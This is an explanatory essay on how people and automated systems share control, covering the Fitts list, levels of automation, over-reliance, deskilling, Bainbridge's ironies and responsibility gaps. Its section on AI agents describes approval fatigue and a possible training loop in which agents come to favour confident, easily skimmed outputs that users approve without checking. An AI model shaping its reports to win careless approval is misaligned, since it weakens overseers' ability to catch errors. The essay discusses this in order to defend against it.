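# How people and automated systems share control: responsibility, over-reliance and the loss of skill

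## How a task is divided between a person and a machine

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do something that a person did or could do. Examples include an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude and an AI assistant that drafts a letter. The machine usually takes over only part of a job, and a person remains to set its goals, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Other people often hold that person responsible if the result is bad. Engineers and psychologists have studied this arrangement since the middle of the twentieth century, at first largely in aviation, and their vocabulary has since spread to medicine, driving and office work.

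People automate tasks for several reasons, including cost. A computer can go through a stack of images faster than a doctor can, and it applies the same rule to the last image as to the first. A remotely controlled arm can work on a seabed where a diver's life would be at risk. When a clinic cannot hire a specialist, software may give its patients an opinion they would otherwise go without. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote the psychologist Christopher Wickens on the purposes of automation: to do what people cannot do, to do what people do badly or only with great effort, and to help people where their abilities fall short.

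### Giving each function to whoever does it better

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to the machine. Research on it began with *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues prepared for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Comparing people with the machines of the day, they thought people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning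 deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, this "Fitts list" implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person, but the group also said that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and named cost, training and the upkeep of skill as further considerations. They doubted that people could watch a complex automatic machine and take over successfully when it broke down. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, noted in his foreword that readers might dispute its view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines and that designers might do better to give the monitoring to machines as well.

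The list has drawn criticism ever since, much of which de Winter and Dodou collect. Some of the criticism is that machines have improved. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, but machine learning now does. The human-factors researcher Nehemiah Jordan raised a deeper objection in 1963. He argued that to compare a person with a machine, you have to describe what the person does in a machine's terms, and once you can describe a function that exactly, you can generally build a machine to perform it. The human side of the list can then only shrink. Fitts, who by 1962 thought his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading", had made much the same argument that year. He said that if we can't build a machine to do what a person does, that shows only that we don't yet understand how the person does it.

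In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two researchers on safety and human error, challenged a different assumption that the list seems to imply, which is that an engineer can move one function from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the person's job. If a hospital uses software to find small spots on lung scans, for example, the radiologist (the doctor who interprets medical images) gains the new job of judging the software's marks, which no such list includes for either the person or the machine.

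De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what engineers in fact automate, and as a description it is fairly accurate. Engineers have mostly automated the routine and repetitive parts of work and left diagnosis, planning and improvisation to people. But a rule that correctly predicts which functions a machine will get doesn't show whether the remaining functions add up to a job that a person can do well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the problems with this leftover work in 1983, and called them the "ironies of automation".

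### Levels of automation

The Fitts list treats each function as belonging either to the person or to the machine. Much automation falls somewhere between, and the 1951 report had already sketched four possible arrangements for air traffic control, from fully automatic operation down to human controllers with good displays. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, turned the idea into a scale. They were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator can steer every movement of a mechanical arm or leave some of the movements to a computer. Their scale has ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

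1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists the possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
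9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than the steps on either side of it, because level 6 is the first level at which the machine goes ahead even if the person is asleep.

Designers became interested in the intermediate levels of automation partly for the operator's sake. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, describe these levels as a way to keep the operator involved in what the system is doing. The level can also change over time. A driver can hand the steering to the car on a motorway and take it back at the exit, which engineers call trading control. Sharing control means that the person and the machine work on the same task at the same time, as when the driver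 steers while the car nudges the wheel to stay in its lane.

### Four functions, and a radiologist

A single number for the level of automation does not show which part of a task the machine performs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree.

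Software could perform four functions for a radiologist who reads chest scans for signs of lung cancer. To help her acquire information, it might go through several hundred image slices and flag each spot that could be a tumour. She looks at the marked spots, and should also check the rest of the scan, then works out for herself what each spot is. If the software also analyses the information, it estimates how likely each spot is to be cancerous and ranks the spots, or ranks the morning's patients so that she reads the most worrying scans first. At the third function, it recommends a course of action, such as a repeat scan in three months for one patient and a biopsy for another. At the fourth, it writes the report and sends it to the patient's doctor.

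The borders between the functions are not sharp, since software can hardly flag a spot without analysing the image a little. But the split shows differences that a single overall level would hide. One hospital might let the software flag and rank every lung scan but require a radiologist to approve each report before it is sent. The first two functions are then almost wholly automatic, and the last is at level 5. Another hospital might skip the ranking and the recommendations, and let the software send out reports on scans with no flagged spots and inform the radiologist afterwards, which is level 7. The radiologist at the first hospital sees every patient's images before a report goes out, though in an order the software has chosen, while the one at the second may never look at most of them.

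Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model as a guide for designers, because they held that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. A designer who follows it first asks how each choice will affect the person's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skill, and then considers how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action could do.

### Supervisory control and the loop

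Engineers use the term supervisory control for an arrangement in which a machine acts and a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Suppose an operator on a ship wants an undersea arm to unscrew a nut. She could guide each turn with a joystick, or she could use supervisory control and give the arm a short program telling it to grip the nut, turn it, pull gently, and repeat these steps if the nut resists. She then watches, ready to take over with the joystick. Her work has shifted from turning the nut to planning, instructing and monitoring. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, an early survey of such work, the National Research Council (1983) observed that automation had created more and more jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

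People often describe a supervisor's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve or do something before the system's output takes effect, like the radiologist whose signature releases a report. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or correct it. A human out of the loop has no part in individual decisions, and may learn of them late or never. A designer or a rule assigns these positions, but someone can hold one in name only, as when a radiologist in the loop signs every draft without opening the images. The "out-of-the-loop problem" is a separate term for the slower and poorer takeover by a person who has been watching a process instead of running it. It can affect even a supervisor who has full authority to intervene.

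### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will do its part well when something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. The two often go together, but not always. A radiologist may have little trust in her software and follow it anyway because eighty scans are waiting. She may also trust it completely and still read every scan unaided because hospital rules require it. Researchers therefore can't infer reliance from a questionnaire about trust, or trust from a record of what people did. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) make a similar distinction in *Brainrot*, a paper on AI assistants. They call excessive dependence "over-reliance" and excessive trust "overconfidence", although many other writers use "over-reliance" for both.

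The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that a person chooses to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the person fails to monitor it or makes skewed decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

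Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which even a good detector can produce in large numbers when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 scans show cancer. The software marks 9 of those 10, but it also wrongly marks one in ten of the 990 healthy scans, or 99. Only 9 of its 108 marks, or one in twelve, are correct. A radiologist who finds that eleven in twelve marks are false may well start to ignore them, including the nine that are correct. Designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate of cancer among the people scanned will get this result even from an accurate machine.

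Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse concerns designers and managers. They commit it when they automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Misuse and disuse may follow, and it would be unfair to blame the operator alone for them.

The word "misuse" can be confusing because in discussions of AI it often means using a system for malicious ends. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes the two operator failings more plainly, as overly relying on automated aids and under-using them. The same person can do both with the same software. Over-reliance is following or trusting an automated system when the person should have checked or overruled it, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it was right.

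Automation bias and complacency are narrower terms that describe how over-reliance comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a radiologist does not examine the left lung because the machine has not marked it. Complacency is watching an automated system less closely than its real error rate warrants. For example, after a quiet year, a plant operator might glance at the gauges once an hour even though the controller still fails often enough to need a look every ten minutes.

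### Losing, missing and gaining skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill by a person or an occupation because a machine now does the work that exercised it. Fitts and colleagues already gave the standard example, a pilot who relies so much on the autopilot that his manual flying deteriorates. In never-skilling, a learner never acquires the skill. For example, a trainee doctor who has always let software propose the possible diagnoses may never learn to list them herself. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, adds "mis-skilling", in which the learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a sound one.

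Deskilling and never-skilling require different tests. Comparing a person with her earlier self can reveal deskilling. A trainee never had the skill to lose, and she may even improve every year, so the right comparison is with someone who learned without the machine. An occupation can also lose a skill that none of its members loses, if older practitioners keep it until they retire and younger ones never acquire it.

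Upskilling is a gain in skill that comes from working with a machine or from the tasks it frees a person to do. For example, a radiologist who no longer has to measure spots may get better at rare and difficult cases by spending more time on them. Tsim and colleagues use the word more strictly for learners, who must take on the task with the right kind of help, build up knowledge of it, and need less help over time, not just finish more work with the machine.

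### Control, responsibility and competence

Who controls a task, who is responsible for its result and who can still do it are separate questions, but people have confused them from the start. Fitts and colleagues titled one part of their report "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines", by which they meant the division of work. They did not discuss blame there.

The radiologist who signs each report that the software drafts has formal control, because she can refuse to sign. But if the hospital allows her forty seconds a report, she has little control in practice. She is still fully responsible, and the patient, the hospital and perhaps a court will hold her to account for what she signed. Her ability to read a scan if the software failed is separate from both her control and her responsibility, and depends on how often she reads one without help.

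Control, responsibility and skill can be separated in other ways. If a hospital lets software send out reports on its own, its radiologists may keep their skill by reading other scans but have no control over those reports. If one of the reports harms a patient, it may seem that nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. A trainee who reads a scan alone at night, with the software switched off, has full control of the reading, but she may not yet be competent to do it, and her supervisor may have to answer for it.

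## Why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that supervising a machine is often harder than doing the job by hand, and that part of the supervision is impossible. An irony, in her sense, is a set of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one would expect. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows near their target values, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

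### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who consider the operator unreliable try to replace the operator with automation. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought their mistakes could be a major source of trouble in running a plant. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator generally has to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't working.

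Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. When an experienced operator raises the temperature of a process by ten degrees, she makes a few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly to the new level. A novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may handle the process like a novice. If the temperature starts to swing, she can't easily tell whether the original fault or her own correction is the cause. She is also taking over because something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

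The operator must also work out what is wrong, which requires knowing the plant. People remember best what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject in which her readers once passed an exam and which they have ignored ever since. People also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from lectures without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skill of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have this skill.

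Besides this general knowledge, an operator needs to know what the plant is doing today. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over at once from a failing automatic controller has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings was a classic way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

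She thought another irony was more serious. A company installs a controller because the controller can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as the controller makes it, and can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgment should determine which ones are acceptable.

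The evidence for these steps is uneven. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance and studies of expert and novice operators, but she could only make a forecast about the next generation of operators. Her evidence on how operators feel about such work was a preliminary correlational study and an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

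### Her remedies

Bainbridge's recommendations depend largely on how quickly a failure develops. If stopping the plant is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically. If the operator has several minutes to think, a manual shutdown can work. Some reactor failures develop within seconds and need an automatic response. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant. For failures between these two speeds, operators can gain time with responses they have rehearsed repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

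She recommended alarms to help people notice failures, and alarms on those alarms if necessary, though too many flashing red lights would confuse people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a slow leak hides the leak until it can no longer compensate. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She opposed artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

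To maintain manual skill, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Even a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but teaching fast and accurate reactions requires an expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. This leads to her "final irony", that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

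### Out of the loop

If a car that has been steering itself along a motorway suddenly hands back control, the driver may not know that there is a lorry beside her, even though she still knows how to drive. The engineer Mica Endsley attributes this out-of-the-loop problem to a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what it means. In slides from 2000, Endsley distinguishes the difficulty of detecting that the system has failed from the difficulty of understanding what state it is in.

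In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept greatly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working with the information to passively receiving it.

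Endsley (2017) argues in *From Here to Autonomy* that as engineers add automation and make it more reliable, the people who oversee it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. She calls this the "automation conundrum". Complacency, excessive trust and boredom get worse as the automation improves, according to *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news report on her work.

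Lost awareness and lost skill need different remedies. Simulator practice may maintain a pilot's flying skill, but it won't let him know what his aircraft has been doing for the last ten minutes. An intermediate level of automation, explored in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, gives him a reason to follow the flight as it happens.

### What happens to total risk

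Endsley's conundrum is about what people can do once the automation has failed. Better automation fails less often, so it doesn't necessarily cause more accidents.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine fails once in 100 operations, and that its operators, who get plenty of practice, rescue 95% of the failures. In 10,000 operations there are 100 failures and 5 losses. A better machine fails once in 1,000 operations, but its operators are out of practice and rescue only 60% of the failures. In 10,000 operations there are 10 failures and 4 losses, so total losses fall even though the operators are much worse at rescuing failures.

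If a machine fails with probability *f* and people rescue a share *r* of the failures, the loss rate is *f*(1 − *r*). The better machine fails with probability 0.001, so it matches the older one's loss rate of 0.0005 when *r* is 50%. If its operators rescue fewer than half of the failures, there are more losses than before. A machine that failed less than once in 2,000 operations would have a lower loss rate than the older one even if nobody rescued any failures.

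The gain in this example is small, and other effects could cancel it. Automation tends to remove the easy failures first, so the ones that remain may be worse. If the average loss does over 25% more harm than before, the better machine does more harm in total. Operators can also step in when nothing is wrong, and if they ruined one sound operation in 10,000 that way, they would cancel the gain.

Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect *r* to fall as *f* falls. How far it falls has to be measured, and her paper has no figures that would settle it for any plant. A study of failures alone wouldn't settle it either. In the example, someone who looked only at failures would see the share ending in loss rise from 5% to 40%, and could easily conclude that the better machine was more dangerous.

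### Where the argument does not apply

Bainbridge's argument assumes that the system needs a person to fall back on. Some systems don't, as she recognised when she recommended automatic shutdown. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, list other options an organisation may have if it loses an automatic checker. It could use a second checker, postpone the decision, suspend the service or bring in outside experts in time. Driverless taxis are an intermediate case. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, note that Waymo's cars complete rides with no driver, at crash rates below human benchmarks, and call a remote specialist for guidance when the road ahead is ambiguous. The specialist advises the car, which is much easier than taking the wheel at speed.

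The argument also assumes that practice stops, but regulators in some occupations require it to continue. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and must otherwise complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Such rules can maintain skill, but they are based on hours and landings, which only roughly indicate what a person could do in an emergency. Encouraging practice without requiring it may achieve less. The Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did. Researchers have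 since measured the unaided skill of pilots and doctors, and the results differ by skill.

Automation can also help people do their share of the work. Bainbridge cites a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they did not have to steer at the same time.

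### People who make the machine work

So far this section has described people only as rescuers who step in when automation fails, often with poor results. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that human factors research, their own field, has treated variation in how people work as a defect ever since Fitts, and has tried to remove it with training, procedures, design and automation. They think no system would function without this variation.

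Hollnagel and Dekker argue that work never goes quite as its designers imagined. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams received a new system for monitoring heart patients during surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to set it up afresh before each operation by matching cables to channels, assigning labels and opening a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. The monitor was useful only because they adapted it every time. Hollnagel and Dekker add that in unusual situations it can be safer to depart from a procedure than to follow it. Bainbridge had noticed the same tension, calling it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

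If they are right, the calculation of total risk may make the machine look safer than it is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a machine has one recorded failure in every 1,000 operations, while its operators correct four more faults before anyone counts them. If those operators leave or lose their skill, the failure rate rises to five in 1,000. With 60% of failures rescued, that means 20 losses in 10,000 operations, rather than the 4 implied by the recorded rate.

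However, Hollnagel and Dekker argue from selected cases and don't count how often improvisation prevents or causes harm. They also accept that managers should keep the variation within limits, so the dispute is partly about where to set them. They advise designers to ask the people who do a job, before changing it, why they work as they do and what gets in their way.

### Skill as something a firm can run down

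Bainbridge described the decay of skill as something designers cause unintentionally. Two economic models from 2026 instead treat it as a choice, in which an organisation can maintain its stock of skill at a cost or let it run down.

In the model of Singh and colleagues, an AI system does a task better than a worker but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do it alone. The firm chooses the worker's engagement, which is the share of the work routed through her while the AI is running. More engagement lowers current output, because she is less capable than the AI, but it builds the skill she needs when the AI fails. If γ is the rate at which unused skill erodes, φ the rate of learning and π the probability that the AI fails, skill holds steady when engagement equals γ/(φπ + γ). The worker therefore needs more engagement to keep her skill when the AI fails less often, which is Bainbridge's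 final irony. With the rates used in two of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3, φ = 0.5), she needs engagement of about 55% if the AI fails half the time and about 98% if it fails once in 100 times.

A firm whose workers can't leave invests most in its least skilled workers, because they cost the least to bring up to a usable standard. It invests less as it expects the AI to become more reliable. The quality of the AI's work while it is running doesn't affect the investment, because the firm needs the worker's skill only when the AI is down.

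The results change if workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages and differ only in the skill a worker can gain there. The firms then compete for workers by offering practice, and tend to offer the most to the more skilled of those who are still below the AI's level. But workers take their skill with them when they leave. If workers care little about the difference in training, firms invest no more in it than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and typically less. In one numerical example, a firm that trains its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that trains nobody and hires from the same pool earns 7.732.

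These results depend on the model's assumption about how skill decays. It assumes that unused skill decays faster the further the AI is ahead of the worker, and that a worker at least as good as the AI loses none. A captain who flies better than the autopilot would then never get rusty, however rarely she flew. Bainbridge's description of experts who lost skill by watching a machine instead of doing the work suggests otherwise.

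Gan and Gan consider an organisation that looks for a particular kind of error, using both people and an automatic checker that is sometimes unavailable. The organisation knows that skill decays and, in the main illustration, bears the full loss from every error it misses. It still keeps less human skill when it has a better checker, because extra skill then catches few additional errors while the checker is working. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations, each after a long period without interruptions to the checker.

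| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. They show the same trade-off as the invented arithmetic, but here the organisation has chosen it. Over a long period that includes interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, and the one with the worst misses 15.0%. During interruptions alone, the order reverses: the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, and the one with the worst misses 23.0%.

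An organisation that wants to be safe in the worst case therefore cannot rely on the policy with the lowest average cost. In the simulation, requiring people to always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. A cheaper measure for emergencies is to accept more false alarms. If the organisation with the best checker accepts them on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5%.

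A promise to retrain people after a failure does not help at first. Suppose the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation must make four rounds of decisions with the skill it already has, so it has to start with a skill level of 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

When a machine does better work without becoming more reliable, a firm with captive workers lets skill run down in Gan and Gan's model but not in Singh and colleagues' model. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about what a person contributes while the machine is running. Singh and colleagues assume that the worker only gets in the way of a superior machine, whereas Gan and Gan assume that she catches errors it misses. A radiologist who sometimes spots a tumour the software missed is closer to the worker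 in Gan and Gan's model. Gan and Gan admit that some tools make expert judgment more valuable, in which case improving the tool could be a reason to keep more skill.

Both models assume that less practice means less skill later. Gan and Gan acknowledge that existing evidence does not isolate this link, and they propose an experiment to isolate it, in which an employer would introduce a checker to its teams in random order, then test each team at intervals with the checker switched off.

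### Approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. It may edit files, run code or send messages, and it often asks its user for permission first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that Bainbridge's ironies apply to the people who give that permission. Endsley (2023) had already argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that the old warnings still hold for AI, and that people find it especially hard to understand AI systems and recognize their limits.

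Bainbridge's plant operator watched a display on which hardly anything happened, whereas an agent's user may face a long series of requests, nearly all of them harmless, and soon approve them without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. It resembles the behavior of the operator who wrote down readings without noticing what they were. The agent also plans and acts faster than a person can review. Bainbridge advised slowing the computer to a pace its operator could follow, but for many users speed is the reason to have an agent.

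Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that the controllers Bainbridge wrote about did not pose. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them. If developers count a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careless approval even more likely.

Their remedies include having users record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers would arrange breaks and ensure that nobody approves work they personally benefit from. The agent would complete related steps together and present them for one review, with a separate check before any consequential action. Deployers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which Gan and Gan also recommend. Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures applies here, because reviewers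 who keep finding planted errors may lose trust in a sound system. Telling them that some errors are tests might help, but it would also make the test less like ordinary work.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but add that a tired reviewer may not read them and that a fluent explanation can increase trust the agent has not earned. The third is that developers will make agents so well behaved that nobody needs to watch them. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on user approval cannot produce those advances if users have stopped checking.

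The first reply is persuasive that the job is difficult, but less persuasive about lasting harm. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and support this with research on older automation, studies of students and other users of AI, and programmers' own accounts. None of these follows people who supervise agents over months to see whether they get worse at it. The training loop is also a possibility, which Mitchell and colleagues infer from how developers train these systems. Developers could look for it by having independent reviewers re-examine a sample of approved actions, and checking whether the approval rate stays high while the quality of the approved work falls.

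## Who is responsible when control is shared: the philosophical arguments

Employers, courts and the public usually hold the supervisor of a machine to account for what it does, even if she had little chance of supervising it well. Philosophers disagree about whether this is fair, and about whether it would be fairer to blame someone else or nobody. Most of them start from two conditions for being responsible for a harm. The control condition is that the person had enough influence over what happened. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what she was doing and what might follow from it. Ignorance excuses people only when it isn't their own fault, so a host who unknowingly serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy is excused unless the guest had told him and he wasn't listening.

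Suppose a night nurse has to give a patient a drug that the kidneys remove from the blood. Software recommends 400 milligrams, and the pump won't start until the nurse confirms the dose, which she does. But the patient's kidneys have been failing since the afternoon, so the right dose is 200 milligrams, and the overdose destroys part of his hearing. The software was trained on records from hospitals where staff tested a patient's kidneys whenever they suspected trouble, so it treats the lack of a recent test as a sign of healthy kidneys. This patient had no recent test because it was a weekend and the laboratory was short of staff.

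The nurse had some control, since she could have refused to confirm. Whether she meets the knowledge condition depends on why she didn't know. If she had been trained to look for a recent kidney test and had time to look, her ignorance was partly her fault. If the hospital had told her that the software checked the kidneys itself, her ignorance probably wasn't her fault.

### Matthias's argument

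Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. With an ordinary machine, he says, the user can read in the manual what the machine will do, and a user who then switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

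For a learning machine, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned.
3. Often the user can't either, because the machine has information that she lacks or acts too fast for her to follow.
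4. In such cases, therefore, neither the makers nor the user are responsible for what the machine does.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible also depends on the assumption that the machine isn't, and most writers on the subject accept that assumption. Matthias thought society could avoid this responsibility gap only by giving up learning machines, which he did not consider realistic.

Matthias supports the claim about makers by describing how programming has changed. Programmers once wrote every instruction and could find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so programmers can only test it on examples. A system that learns by trial and error while in use keeps changing after those tests, and it has to make mistakes to improve. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and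 makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving him waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have foreseen that delay.

This claim is less convincing when developers finish training a system before they release it, as with the dosing software. They can then test it for as long as they like, though they may not think to test it on a ward with a slow laboratory.

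One example Matthias gives for the claim about users is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. He says that requiring a pathologist to check each diagnosis wouldn't solve the problem, because a place that had one wouldn't need the system. But hospitals also use such software alongside their own specialists, and in those cases the claim depends on how much the specialists can actually check.

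The first premise is the most doubtful, because people are often responsible for harms that they could foresee only in general terms. A man who drives past a school at twice the speed limit and hits a child is responsible, even though he couldn't have predicted which child he would hit. Matthias rejects a reply of this kind. He says that knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. That may be true of the particular error, but the manufacturer might still be responsible for releasing a lift with that error rate. Matthias allows that a manufacturer who failed to warn buyers of the dangers could be responsible for selling the lift. He distinguishes this from responsibility for what the lift did, and much of the later debate is about whether the two are really different.

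### Weapons and the wish to punish

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could make mistakes, and the commander who launched it did not pick the target. The weapon did, but nobody can punish a weapon. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander, but it still makes no sense to blame the weapon. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

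In 2016 the legal philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". After a serious injury people want to see someone punished, but if a robot caused the injury there may be nobody who deserves it. People may then punish a scapegoat, because they still want punishment. Paying the victim would not remove this gap. Danaher returned to the subject in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022).

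### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that responsibility can be lacking in at least four ways.

In a culpability gap, which Matthias described, someone suffers a wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. If the patient asks why he received 400 milligrams, the nurse can say only that the software recommended it. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot give the public the explanation they owe. If the hospital is public and a private company wrote the software, the company may refuse to disclose how it works, and the hospital's managers may not know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that when a public agency automates its decisions, much of its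 case workers' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens never meet.

An active responsibility gap exists before anything has gone wrong, when people who ought to prevent harm don't realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. For example, the developers of the dosing software might each assume checking for missing tests is someone else's job. Danaher mentions a further gap, in which nobody compensates the victim, listed in a 2020 report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles.

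These gaps can occur separately. After an inquiry, the hospital may be able to explain exactly why the patient received too much of the drug but find nobody who deserves blame, because explaining the overdose afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have prevented it. Conversely, an officer who knowingly launches an unpredictable weapon near civilians is culpable even if nobody can ever explain why it fired.

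Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the problem existed before learning machines. In a large bureaucracy, so many people contribute to a decision that it can be impossible to blame any one of them, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and a technical process that few of them understand.
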